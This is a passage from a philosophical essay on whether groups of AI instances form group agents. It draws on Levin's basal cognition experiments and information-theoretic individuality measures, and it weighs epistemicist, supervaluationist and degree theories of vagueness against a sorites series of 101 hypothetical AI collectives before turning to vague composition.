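Developers can make the voices explicit. *DialogueReason* (2025) describes one model that reasons as a dialogue between roles and connects the approach to Minsky. In such a model, one role might propose analogies and another might look for counterexamples.

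Suppose a single instance writes a discussion among ten such roles. Now suppose ten instances of the same model take one role each, and each reads the whole transcript, including every role's instructions, before adding to it. In both cases, the same model computes the next word from the same text. Apart from chance variation, the ten instances will write what the single instance would have written, so nobody could tell from the transcript how many instances produced it.

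We can then separate the ten gradually. Each gets one sentence that the others can't read, then two, and so on, until they have nothing in common and are the unconnected workers of stage 1. This sorites series starts with something indistinguishable from a single agent's reasoning and ends with ten separate agents. If its middle cases are borderline, the line between an individual and a collective is as blurred as the line between an aggregate and a group agent.

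This doesn't show that the ten instances with a shared transcript have a group goal. Someone writing a play about ten quarrelling characters is one agent with the goal of finishing the play, even if the characters agree on nothing. Likewise, a single instance that writes ten roles may only be trying to continue the discussion well. The ten instances are a group agent with the goal of repairing the program only if their discussion produces a plan that guides what they do next.

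The shared transcript does change what we should expect of borderline collectives. If a person's unity is itself a matter of integration, as Nagel suggested, individuals can be unclear cases too, and a group can fall between being as unified as a person and being merely many agents. Such a group would be no more mysterious than a split-brain patient. Part of this integration is easy to check in AI instances, because an engineer can list what each instance knows that the others cannot read and see whether the group's decisions still take it into account.

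## Is agency continuous from cells to groups?

Minsky and Dennett looked for simpler agents inside a mind. Some biologists go further down, to single cells, and hold that agency increases gradually from there through animals to groups. If they are right, a borderline AI collective is one of many unclear cases on a scale that may have no point where agency begins.

Much of this work belongs to a research programme called basal cognition, which studies memory, learning and decision-making in organisms without brains. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, gives two reasons to study such organisms. They too live in a complex and dangerous world, so they benefit from detecting and storing information, and animal cognition had to evolve from something simpler. *The brain is not mental!* contrasts this "biogenic" approach, which starts from biology and works up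 to humans, with an "anthropogenic" one, which starts from human cognition and works down. The starting point matters because cells lack most human beliefs and intentions, but people regulate themselves much as cells do, on a larger scale.

### Frog faces

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) uses "goal" as engineers do, for the state that a feedback system works towards. The system compares current conditions with a set point, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats, as a thermostat does with temperature. We can look for such a goal by disturbing the system, or starting it in an unusual state, and checking whether it still reaches the same end state.

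Levin's examples come from growing bodies. Researchers altered tadpoles to put their eyes and jaws in the wrong places. The organs moved along paths they never take in normal development and stopped once they formed a largely normal frog face. An early embryo cut in half can develop into two normal bodies. No single cell has the layout of a face as its set point, so Levin attributes the goal to the cells together.

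The tadpole copes with far more kinds of variation than Pettit's sunflower, but it is less clear that anything in the tadpole represents a face, as List and Pettit's definition would require.

### Two-headed flatworms

Experiments on flatworms, which can regrow a missing head or tail, are the best evidence for something like a representation. Their cells, like ours, maintain a voltage between inside and outside, and neighbouring cells exchange signals through channels called gap junctions.

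In one planarian species, researchers used a drug to briefly block gap junctions during regeneration, and worms grew a head at each end. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that these worms regrew two heads when cut again in plain water, and kept doing so long after the drug had left their tissues. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* found that when worms of another species were beheaded and briefly given a similar drug, some grew heads shaped like those of other species, with corresponding changes to the brain, although their genome was unchanged.

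*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which sets out Levin's framework, attributes memory to the body's electrical circuits and describes the growth of bodies as the work of a "collective intelligence". On this reading, a two-headed worm stores a target body shape that differs both from the shape its genome usually produces and from the fragment left after a cut.

A sceptic can compare the worm to a light switch, which also stays in its new position after one press. A network of cells may have two stable patterns without containing anything that represents a worm. Levin could accept this description of the mechanism, since he says we can model goals as attractors, the states a system tends to settle into. He and the sceptic disagree about whether settling into such a state is enough for having a goal.

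### The cognitive light cone

Levin compares agents by the size of their goals. An agent's cognitive light cone is the region of space and time within which it can measure events and try to affect them. A tick has little memory, and senses and acts only on what is next to it. A dog remembers a lot, but we can't get it to care about events two weeks or several miles away. People plan decades ahead and sometimes act on a planetary scale. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) contrasts a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a person who works to stabilise food prices over the coming century.

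Levin warns that these agents don't fall along a single line. A trader who follows markets on every continent but thinks no further than this evening has a wide, short cone, while a gardener who has tended one plot for forty years has a narrow, long one. Neither cone contains the other, which raises the same problem as the rankings of collectives A, B and C.

Cones can also overlap. A swarm, the animals in it, their organs and their cells may all have goals at once, and these goals can conflict. So Levin's account agrees with homuncular views that agents can contain agents, but it adds that the parts form one agent by working towards a larger goal.

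### Cancer as a smaller self

Levin applies the same idea to cancer. Healthy cells maintain organs for decades, often far longer than any one cell lives. Cancer cells multiply and spread as if the rest of the body were only their environment, and may kill the body within a year. Levin argues that the self these cells maintain has shrunk from a body to a single cell, because they have lost the electrical signals that connected them to their neighbours. On this view, they are no more selfish than healthy cells. The shrinkage can be partial. Some tumours contain teeth and hair, which require more organisation than a single cell has, but these tumours are not functional embryos.

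Some evidence suggests that a cell's voltage affects whether it behaves like a cancer cell. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives a resting voltage of −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 millivolts for breast cancer cells from patients. Levin reports that when researchers made the voltage of certain cells less negative in genetically normal tadpoles, healthy pigment cells began to behave like melanoma. Within any one tadpole, either all the pigment cells changed or none did.

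In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (2014), Chernet and Levin gave tadpoles human cancer genes that cause tumour-like growths. They then added ion channels that made distant cells more negative inside, and significantly fewer tadpoles developed growths.

A later result fits poorly with the idea of a shrinking self. If cells become cancerous because they are cut off, blocking connections between cells should lead to more tumours. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) found that disrupting gap junctions led to fewer tumours, with the largest effect when the disruption was far from the cells with the cancer gene. A change in voltage doesn't always have the same effect either. *The Bioelectric Code* points out that a less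 negative voltage gave flatworms extra heads rather than tumours. The experiments therefore support the claim that distant cells influence tumours, but not the simpler claim that connection keeps cells healthy and isolation makes them cancerous.

### Individuality in degrees

We can also ask how far something is an individual without first identifying its goals. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. It allows individuality to be continuous, to occur at any level, and to be nested, so a cell, an ant and a colony can all be individuals to different extents at the same time. Its formulas compare a system with its surroundings, whereas Riedl's synergy formula compares a group with its members.

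Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n, Eₙ the state of its environment, and I mutual information. A vertical bar means "given that we already know". The three main measures are:

- organismal individuality, A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ), which is how well the system's state predicts its next state;
- colonial individuality, A = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ), which is how much the system's state adds to the prediction if we already know the environment;
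- environmental determination, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ | Sₙ), which is how much the environment adds if we already know the system.

Suppose the ten instances, as a group, spend each day either repairing or testing code, and were equally likely to start with either task. The measures, in bits, depend on how the group chooses its task.

| What the group does each day | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the day before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
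| Whatever the user's latest coin flip dictates | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches if the user's coin landed heads, otherwise carries on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whatever is asked by a user who never changes her mind | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the user decides everything, yet A* is 1 because the group's behaviour today predicts its behaviour tomorrow just as well as her wishes do. A attributes tomorrow's behaviour to her, whereas A* attributes it to the group. As with the synergy formula, we would have to intervene to find out which measure is right.

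None of these measures is a measure of agency. If we don't know whether a stone is painted red or white, its colour today tells us its colour tomorrow, so the stone scores 1 on both A* and A. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues' preprint *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) adds that an individual needs a way to correct errors, which helps separate living things from merely physical ones. A stone that repainted itself after every scratch would be a better candidate for an individual, and it would also have a goal in Levin's sense.

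The measures also don't determine exactly where an individual ends. A* and A never fall when we count more things as part of the system, so maximising them would never exclude anything. Krakauer and colleagues say that a precise boundary requires a penalty for size, and somebody has to choose that penalty.

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, used a version of A* to find the level with the most individuality. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each mutation rate, in ecosystems where each species' reproduction depends on the populations of the species it interacts with. They measured how well a group's past population predicted its future population, adjusting for group size. At mutation rates below 0.04, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. At 0.042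 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations remained.

This method needs no cut-off because it picks the level that scores highest. But the simulated groups only need to persist, so a high score doesn't show that a group has goals. The best level can also be unclear if two levels score nearly the same.

Groups of identical members can also fall between the extremes. *Community First Theory* (2026) used measures of the information shared among genetically identical single-celled organisms to place their population midway between a society and an organism.

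Identical members create a further difficulty. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that two exact copies contain the same information, so no property of that information can tell them apart. It therefore defines how separate they are by what happens when we intervene. Individuals appear, split and merge as a parameter of the method varies, and a split that persists over a wide range of values counts as deeper.

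### Are these goals or ordinary regulation?

The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (2025) that calling simple organisms agents explains nothing new. They say natural selection has produced complex feedback mechanisms at many scales, which better explain whatever agency is meant to explain. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha says that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions.

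The tadpole experiments illustrate these critics' point, because one suggested explanation of the results doesn't involve goals or selves. Changing the voltage of cells suppresses tumours, and the review *Xenopus Models of Cancer* reports a suggestion that it does so by making the tumour take up more butyrate, a small molecule that slows the growth of its cells.

The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that agency can have mechanisms and still be real. Photosynthesis consists of light absorption, electron transfers and other chemical steps, but nobody thinks we should therefore stop using the word. Ball also argues that we can infer from natural selection that foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn or when a fox will give up. A theory of agency would describe how animals combine hunger, danger and past experience into a decision.

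This defends the word, but DiFrisco and Gawne also object that explanations by goals are circular. If our only evidence that an organism has a goal is the outcome it reaches, the goal can't explain the outcome. Ball accepts that we need other evidence, and gives the decision-making circuits in a fox's brain as an example. The two-headed worms provide some evidence of this kind, because even before they are cut again, their cells differ in a lasting way from those of ordinary worms. But this evidence is limited, because a stored goal should make the outcome predictable, and the worms that grew other species' heads did so at random.

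Levin thinks we should judge goal language by whether it leads to better prediction and control than rival descriptions. By this standard, it may have been useful in the cancer research if it encouraged people to look for causes far from the tumour, but it adds less once we know about the butyrate.

### Moving a gene and moving a beehive

Levin attributes cognitive horizons even to the chemical networks inside cells. If all such networks are agents, then calling a group of ten AI instances an agent tells us little. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, call the habit of seeing goals everywhere "teleophilia", in response to Levin and Dennett's complaint that biologists suffer from "teleophobia".

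Bourrat and Barron propose testing whether something would maintain itself and reproduce for a time if it were moved to a random place within its normal environment. A gene would fail, because the cell can copy it only at particular places. An organ would fail unless a surgeon reconnected it. Many cells, most organisms and many insect colonies would pass. Beekeepers, for example, routinely move whole hives. If something can survive only in a specific position within a larger system, Bourrat and Barron say we should attribute any goal to the larger system.

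The answer depends on which environment we choose. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other places in the genome. Some lack the necessary enzymes, so they pass the test only when other retrotransposons in the cell supply those enzymes.

Something that passes this test is only a candidate for having goals, because Bourrat and Barron leave open what it takes to represent a goal. They would still allow goal language for things that fail. "The heart is for pumping blood" usefully summarizes what would otherwise take a book to explain, but such summaries can mislead. For example, biologists once explained the behavior of worker bees by saying that they serve the queen, and later found that the workers collectively control her.

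Levin can reply that his scale still distinguishes between agents. "These cells are working towards a limb" is informative, because it lets us predict what they will do if someone disturbs them. I think this reply works, but the information comes from the particular goal rather than the word "agent". Anyone who calls a stage 4 group "an agent to some degree" would still have to say which goal it has and what it would do to reach it.

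### Gradual evolution and gradual agency

Levin assumes that every capacity evolved from simpler versions, and infers that cognition comes in degrees. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself support the inference. Multicellular organisms evolved from single cells, probably through forms that were multicellular only some of the time. It doesn't follow that a lone bacterium is slightly multicellular.

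Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne apply this comparison to agency only by requiring conscious deliberation, which many good definitions don't require. He is right that they need to defend that requirement, but the comparison also works with weaker requirements. If agency requires representations, organisms without them weren't agents to any degree, even if representations then evolved very gradually. As with the boat's spare buoyancy, something can increase smoothly before and after the point at which it makes a difference.

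If representation evolved in thousands of small steps, there were probably organisms that neither clearly had it nor clearly lacked it. A threshold view can allow for such borderline cases, since the threshold may be blurred. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell goes further in Quanta Magazine, saying that agency isn't simply present or absent. His colleague Henry Potter suggests developing indicators for its different dimensions, which would be useful on any of these views.

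### Human and AI collectives

Recent work in this tradition makes fairly cautious claims about groups of people and machines. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) describes human societies as carrying out distributed computation and uses a parallel with neurons to support the slogan that "all intelligence is collective". The slogan doesn't mean that every collective is an agent.

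*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) applies Levin's framework to people who use AI assistants with lasting memory. It suggests that when many of these human-AI pairs interact, the resulting patterns "may constitute" a new level in the hierarchy. This is a conjecture, and supporting it would require showing that the pairs together restore the patterns after a disturbance, as the tadpole's organs restored its face.

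*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) uses Levin's method but does not adopt his conclusions. To measure what artificial agents can do, it places them on a continuum with cells, organisms and collectives. It says the value of this approach does not lie in settling the status of artificial agents.

No proper theory of agency exists yet, but according to Quanta Magazine, one could help explain how collective goals arise, how they break down in cancer, and what it would take to build machines that form their own goals.

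Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, think that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. Organisms have to keep counteracting their own decay, and they make their own components and reproduce. Soto and Sonnenschein say that a machine that seems to be an agent reflects the agency of the people who made it. The same is true of the tabletop robot, so Soto and Sonnenschein must require more of an agent than List and Pettit do.

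## Is there a hidden line, no fact, or partial truth in borderline cases?

Biologists and philosophers who disagree about which organisms are agents can still agree that the threshold for agency is blurred. It is harder to say what a blurred threshold is. There may be an exact line that nobody can find, there may be no fact about the cases in the middle, or it may be partly true that those cases are agents. Philosophers developed these answers for words like "bald" and "heap", and the choice between them affects what we can truthfully say about a borderline AI collective.

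### One hundred and one groups

Imagine 101 cases, numbered 0 to 100. Each is a group of ten instances with a message board, a shared memory, and a plan that they revise by majority vote, as at stage 5. Each instance makes 100 decisions about its work in a month. In case k, each instance follows the plan in k of those decisions and makes the rest as if there were no plan. In case 0 the instances vote on a plan and then ignore it, and in case 100 they always follow it. Neighbouring cases differ by one decision per instance per month.

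Case 0 looks like an aggregate with an odd ritual. On List and Pettit's conditions, case 100 is a group agent. The following argument seems to prove that it isn't:

- Case 0 is not a group agent.
- For every k from 0 to 99, if case k is not a group agent, neither is case k + 1.
- Therefore, case 100 is not a group agent.

The argument also works backwards. If case 100 is a group agent, and one fewer decision per instance never makes a difference, then case 0 is a group agent too.

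The middle premise must be false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. But in ordinary logic, if it is false, then for some k, case k is not a group agent and case k + 1 is. One more decision per instance would then create an agent, which is hard to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most theorists of vagueness think the paradox has a solution but disagree about what it is.

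### Free will as a model

We might still have missed a principled place for the line. In *“Free Will” is Vague*, Amaya considers the same possibility for free choices and argues against it in two steps.

The conditions that make a choice free come in degrees. If freedom is the ability to do otherwise, for example, someone with a compulsion has less of it than someone with good self-control. Amaya argues that no point on such a scale is the right place to draw a line between free and unfree choices. Suppose a choice is free only if earlier events didn't fully determine it, so that its probability beforehand was below 1. At around 0.5 the choice looks like chance, and very close to 0 or 1 the person hardly had a real opportunity to do anything else. No exact figure in between stands out. Other differences seem important, such as whether someone can respond to moral reasons or only to self-interested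 ones, but they don't come with a precise scale.

Group agency seems to be similar. We can count how many of a group's decisions follow its plan, but nothing special seems to happen at 53%. Whether the group has a goal at all does matter, but we can't measure that by counting.

The range view doesn't settle borderline cases, because a status can be vague even if nobody has more of it than anybody else. Amaya's example is adulthood. Every adult is equally an adult, yet there is no exact moment when a child becomes one.

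Experiments could still reveal a natural line, for instance if groups from case 63 onwards reliably noticed that their plans were failing and earlier groups did not. Amaya's argument is therefore weaker for AI collectives than for free will, to the extent that we can test the collectives for such jumps.

Amaya also shows how small steps can mislead us. Derk Pereboom describes four scenarios in which a man called Plum decides to kill someone. Scientists manipulate Plum's brain in the first two, his community's training practices lead him to the decision in the third, and ordinary causes determine it in the fourth. Pereboom starts with the scientists, finds no significant difference between one scenario and the next, and concludes that Plum is never free. Michael McKenna starts from the ordinary case and works backwards to conclude that even the manipulated Plum may be free. Amaya thinks both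 arguments exploit the vagueness of "free", much as the sorites exploits the vagueness of "heap". Pereboom denies this because he thinks the scenarios don't differ in any factor that could matter to responsibility. Amaya answers that they differ in how much outside influence Plum is under.

A developer can use the same trick by arguing that a collective differs only slightly from one that is clearly not an agent, and a critic can use it by arguing that the collective differs only slightly from one that clearly is.

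### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, argues that a word's boundary depends on how everyone uses it, in a way too complicated to work out. He compares this to predicting the weather months from now.

Suppose that case 53 is the first group agent. If an engineer guesses this, she is right, but she doesn't know it. If people had used the word "agent" slightly differently, the line would have been at 54, and she would have made the same guess and been wrong. Williamson concludes that knowledge requires a margin for error. If the margin is five cases, she can know that a case is a group agent only if it is case 58 or later, and that it isn't one only if it is case 47 or earlier. The ten cases from 48 to 57 are borderline because nobody can know which side of the line they are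 on.

This solves the paradox without changing logic, since the middle premise is false at the step from 52 to 53. But it is hard to see how people's messy use of a word could fix such an exact line. "Group agent" seems even less likely than "bald" to have one, because few people use the term, and those who do disagree about the rescuers on the beach.

*Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) describes a way around this problem for some words. People use "orangutan" loosely, but if nature separates orangutans from other apes, the word may refer to that natural group even though we can't trace its exact edge. Philosophers call such a group a reference magnet. If agency exists independently of our explanations, as List thinks, it might be a reference magnet too, which would make a hidden line more plausible. If agency consists in how well talk of goals predicts behaviour, as Dennett at times suggested,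 an exact natural line is much less likely.

Another objection is that we can't seriously wonder where the line is. The philosopher Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold of old age. Likewise, an engineer who worried that a single decision had created an agent would seem confused. Epistemicists reply with a betting argument, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the engineer bet, for each of the 100 steps, that the group did not become an agent at that step, she would be certain to lose one bet. So she should give each step some small probability, averaging 1%. This reply works only if one of the steps is the line, which the epistemicists' opponents deny.

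Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, defends a version of epistemicism without a single sharp line. Every case either is or isn't a group agent, but in the middle range the two kinds are scattered irregularly. Case 50 might be an agent, case 51 not, and case 52 an agent again. Watson thinks we should expect this if meaning depends on use. In this series, this has the strange result that a group can stop being an agent because its members follow its plan more often. More neighbouring cases also differ in status, but Watson can accept this because he thinks our intuitions support only the generalisation that tiny changes don't make a difference. That generalisation can be true despite exceptions, just as "dogs bark" is true although some dogs don't.

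### Every admissible way of drawing the line

Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine, writing in the 1970s, and Rosanna Keefe hold that a vague word has many admissible precisifications, or ways of making it exact. Nothing about the word selects one of them, so it has no hidden boundary. On this view, a sentence is true if it is true on all the precisifications, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

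Suppose for simplicity that there are only three admissible ways to make "group agent" precise, and that they require the instances to follow the plan in at least 40%, 60% and 80% of their decisions, respectively.

| Case | Line at 40 | Line at 60 | Line at 80 | Is it a group agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | no | no | no |
| 50 | yes | no | no | indeterminate |
| 70 | yes | yes | no | indeterminate |
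| 90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

It is neither true nor false that case 50 is a group agent, and this isn't because we are ignorant. Yet "case 50 is a group agent or it isn't" is true, because it is true on every precisification, that is, wherever we draw the line. The middle premise of the paradox is false because it fails on every precisification, at case 39, 59 or 79. It follows that "some case is the first group agent" is true. But no case is definitely the first, since cases 40, 60 and 80 are each the first on only one of the three precisifications.

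Critics find it evasive to say that there is a first group agent but no sharp line. Supervaluationists reply that "it is true that some case is the first" and "there is some case of which it is true that it is the first" mean different things, and that only the second describes a sharp line. Similarly, if Maria promises to bring a bottle of wine, she has to bring some bottle, but no particular one. The example makes the distinction intelligible, but truth may not work like obligation.

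Williamson objects to supervaluationism, which accepts that case 50, a borderline case, either is or isn't a group agent, but denies that the sentence "case 50 is a group agent" is either true or false. He argues that if case 50 is a group agent, the sentence is true, and if it isn't, the sentence is false, so the sentence must be one or the other. To avoid this conclusion, supervaluationists have to give up the principle that a sentence is true just when things are as it describes them, or else understand truth differently. Keefe admits the theory has counterintuitive results but thinks it does better overall than its rivals.

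### Truth in degrees

Degree theorists hold that a sentence can be partly true. In our series, we can let "case k is a group agent" be true to degree k/100, so "case 50 is a group agent" is true to degree 0.5.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised rules for calculating with such values. "Not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A. "A or B" has the higher of their two values, and "A and B" has the lower. "If A then B" has the value 1 unless B's value is lower than A's, in which case its value is 1 minus the difference. "Case 50 is not a group agent" is 0.50 true and "case 51 is not a group agent" is 0.49 true, so the conditional from the first to the second is 0.99 true.

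Every step of the paradox is almost entirely true, which explains well why the argument is so tempting. But we can lose 0.01 of truth at each step, so 100 steps can take us from a complete truth to a complete falsehood.

But the rules give strange results for sentences about case 50. "It is a group agent or it isn't" is only 0.5 true, and "it is a group agent and it isn't" is also 0.5 true. "Case 45 is a group agent and case 50 is not" comes out 0.45 true, although it should be completely false because the members of case 50 follow their plan more often than those of case 45. The rules use only the value of each part and ignore how the parts are connected.

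Dorothy Edgington's degree theory avoids this by dropping the requirement that the values of a compound statement's parts determine its value. Igor Douven and Lieven Decock propose that her degrees have the structure of probabilities. On that reading, "it is a group agent or it isn't" has the value 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for case 50. The claim that the line falls at any particular step is true only to degree 0.01, but the values for all 100 steps add up to 1, so it is completely true that some case is the first group agent.

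| Sentence | Epistemicism | Supervaluationism | Łukasiewicz | Edgington, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 50 is a group agent | true or false, but unknowable | neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Case 50 is a group agent or it isn't | true | true | 0.5 | 1 |
| Some case is the first group agent | true | true | 0.5 | 1 |
| The middle premise of the paradox | false | false | 0.99 | 0 |

Nicholas Smith still calculates a sentence's degree of truth from those of its parts, but he redefines validity so that the laws of classical logic hold.

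The main objection to every version is that the numbers seem arbitrary. Nothing seems to make "case 50 is a group agent" 0.5 true rather than 0.47. The series at least has an obvious scale, because only one thing varies. But collective A was closely integrated and lasted a day, while collective B was loose and lasted for months, and it may not make sense to ask which of them it is truer to call a group agent. Smith responds by allowing a vague word to have many acceptable interpretations instead of one. We can then say only what holds on all of them, which for A and B may be very little.

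Degrees of truth are different from degrees of agency. On the range view, nothing is half a group agent, but someone could still hold that it is half true that case 50 is past the threshold. One group can also have more agency than another without any sentence being partly true, just as it can be simply true that Ann is taller than Bob.

### The borderline of the borderline

Supervaluationists wanted to avoid a sharp line between agents and non-agents, but their view produces two. With lines at 40, 60 and 80, case 39 is definitely not a group agent, cases 40 to 79 are indeterminate, and case 80 is definitely a group agent. Degree theory has a similar problem, because "case 99 is a group agent" is only partly true while "case 100 is a group agent" is completely true. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness, the apparent fact that "borderline" has borderline cases of its own.

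MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, thinks epistemicism is so hard to reject because its rivals face the same objection. People object that it implies boundaries we cannot know, but theories with gaps or degrees of truth imply them too. If we have to explain our ignorance of boundaries anyway, we might as well keep epistemicism's simpler logic.

Supervaluationists can answer that "admissible" is also vague, so it is unsettled whether we may draw the line at 39. But we must then ask which ways of making "admissible" precise are admissible. Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that Keefe's theory fails to deal with higher-order vagueness and that fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, may do better. It isn't obvious that fuzzy logic does better, because a scale of exact values has a sharp line at every point. The degree theorist's best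 reply is probably that the scale is only a model, just as we can approximate a circle by a polygon with many sides without believing that circles have corners.

Epistemicists can explain higher-order vagueness as ignorance about our ignorance. Our engineer can know that a case is a group agent only from case 58 on. If the same margin applies to what she knows about her own knowledge, she can know that she knows it only from case 63 on. Repeating this gives nine layers of knowledge at case 98, but a tenth would require a case 103, so even case 100 isn't clear at every level. This is strange, but it doesn't require any new kind of sharp line.

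Fine has since changed his mind, arguing in 2020 that nothing is borderline by itself, only relative to a range of cases. An engineer who goes through all 101 groups has to suspend judgment somewhere, but she doesn't have to do so about any particular group. If he is right, we can't call any single AI collective intrinsically borderline.

MacFarlane wants to do without hidden boundaries. When we say something, we intend our audience to recognise what we mean. Someone who calls George tall has no exact threshold in mind for the audience to recognise, so a hidden one plays no part in the conversation. Speakers can also move the line to suit their purposes. With eleven apples on the table, we can ask for "the large apple" or for "a few of the large ones", and both requests make sense.

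MacFarlane concludes in *Vagueness as Indecision* that calling a borderline apple large expresses a plan to count apples of that size as large and invites others to adopt it. On this view, two teams could classify case 50 differently without either missing a fact. But MacFarlane's examples are adjectives like "large", and people who argue about group agency usually think they are arguing about the group rather than about how to use a phrase.

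### Duties that depend on vague terms

Suppose a developer must test a collective as a whole before releasing it if it is a group agent, and otherwise need only test the members. If "group agent" is vague, the duty is vague too. Amaya makes the same point about free will, arguing that if only free actions make people responsible, responsibility has borderline cases wherever freedom does.

Dougherty discusses similar cases in ordinary morality. You may save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, and thirteen may be a borderline number. If you have promised to be on time, you have to pay for a taxi, but not if it costs too much. On the epistemic view, there is an exact number of strangers and an exact price at which your obligations change. Likewise, if case 53 is the first group agent, its developer has a duty that the developer of case 52 lacks, and neither developer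 can know this.

This is a problem if duties must be able to guide action, as some philosophers think, because nobody can act on an unknowable fact. Dougherty adds that if a tiny difference can determine whether an act is permissible, permissibility may matter less than we thought. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends epistemicism against recent arguments of this kind and thinks reflecting on the sorites can teach us something about ethics. Even without knowing whether the duty applies, the developer can satisfy it by testing the whole collective.

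If vagueness comes from our failure to settle what words mean, there are no unknowable duties, but there is another problem. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes someone wondering whether to do something that seems borderline wrong. A linguistic anthropologist tells her that, by her community's conventions, the word "wrong" applies to it. That seems to be the wrong kind of information to settle what she should do. Epistemicists face the same problem if they think the way we use words fixes the line.

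A survey of how engineers use the phrase "group agent" would be an equally poor basis for deciding whether to test a collective. The developer would presumably test it as a whole because its members may do things together that separate tests would miss. If so, the duty to test depends on how the members interact, and "group agent" is only a rough label for the groups where those interactions matter. Defining the duty by those interactions would leave some vagueness, but the developer would no longer need a theory of agency to know what to look for.

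Dougherty also mentions accounts on which the world itself is unsettled, so that even someone who knew everything and spoke a perfectly exact language would find no answer. If group agency were like that, it might be unsettled whether there is an eleventh agent.

### What an engineer can say about case 50

Under all three theories, an engineer isn't justified in saying flatly that the ten instances in case 50 are a group agent, or that they aren't. If you admit that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you admit that you don't know it is seaworthy. Likewise, a company that admits its collective is borderline can't assure customers that it is only ten separate agents.

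What she can say instead depends on the theory. An epistemicist can say that case 50 either is a group agent or isn't, that nobody can know which, and that it is less likely to be one than case 55. A supervaluationist can also say that it either is or isn't, but should add that there is no fact about which. She can still say that if case 50 is a group agent, so is case 55, because this is true wherever we draw the line. A degree theorist can say that "case 50 is a group agent" is about as true as it is false, and truer than the same sentence about case 40. If she follows Łukasiewicz, she should hesitate even to say that case 50 either is or isn't a group agent.

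Two auditors can also fail to agree about case 50 without contradicting each other. Dougherty makes this point with a one-year-old cat that is losing interest in playing with string. If two people both decline to say whether it is a kitten, they haven't reached a shared verdict, but neither thinks the other is wrong.

An engineer may also stipulate a line, for example by defining a group agent as a group that follows its plan in at least 60% of its decisions, but she has to announce it. Nobody can make "group agent" literally mean this just by intending it, any more than they can make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen". If a company applied the 60% rule without disclosing it and reported that its products contain no group agents, readers would understand the claim in its ordinary sense, and the company isn't entitled to make it in that sense.

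## Can it be vague whether a collective exists at all?

A borderline bald man definitely exists, and we are only unsure whether to call him bald. In case 50, ten instances follow their shared plan half the time. If a group agent is an eleventh thing alongside its ten members, it may be unclear whether that eleventh thing exists at all. The philosophers David Lewis and Theodore Sider argue that existence cannot be vague in this way.

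Their argument is about composition, the relation between some things and a whole that they make up. Most people think composition happens only sometimes, a view called restricted composition. Korman, in *The Argument from Vagueness*, gives the example of a hammer's head and handle, which make up a hammer once somebody has fixed them together and presumably make up nothing before that. Universalists think composition always happens, so the head and handle make up something even before they touch, and so do your nose and the Eiffel Tower. Nihilists think it never happens, so there are only particles, some of them arranged in the shape of a hammer.

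### From hammers to universalism

In Korman's reconstruction, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If universalism is false, there can be a sorites series from some things that clearly make up nothing to some that clearly make up something.
2. Every such series contains either borderline cases of composition or a cut-off, meaning two neighbouring cases where composition happens in one and not in the other.
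3. There can't be borderline cases of composition.
4. There can't be cut-offs either.
5. So universalism is true.

A film of somebody assembling the hammer would be a series of this kind, with each frame showing the head slightly further onto the handle. Nihilists reject the first premise because they think the head and handle never form a whole. The argument therefore works only for people who already accept that some things have parts.

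Sider defends the fourth premise by asking what could explain a cut-off. Two neighbouring frames might differ only in that two atoms are a fraction of a nanometre closer together, which seems too little to explain why one frame contains a hammer and the other doesn't. If nothing else explains it, the difference is a brute fact of a kind Sider finds especially hard to accept.

The third premise is more surprising, since composition seems as likely to have borderline cases as baldness. Sider supports it by counting. Imagine a world that contains only a head and a handle, and suppose for simplicity that neither has any parts. If it is borderline whether they make up a hammer, it is also borderline whether the world contains two things or three. But we can say that there are exactly two things without mentioning hammers or parts:

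∃x∃y(x ≠ y & ∀z(z = x ∨ z = y))

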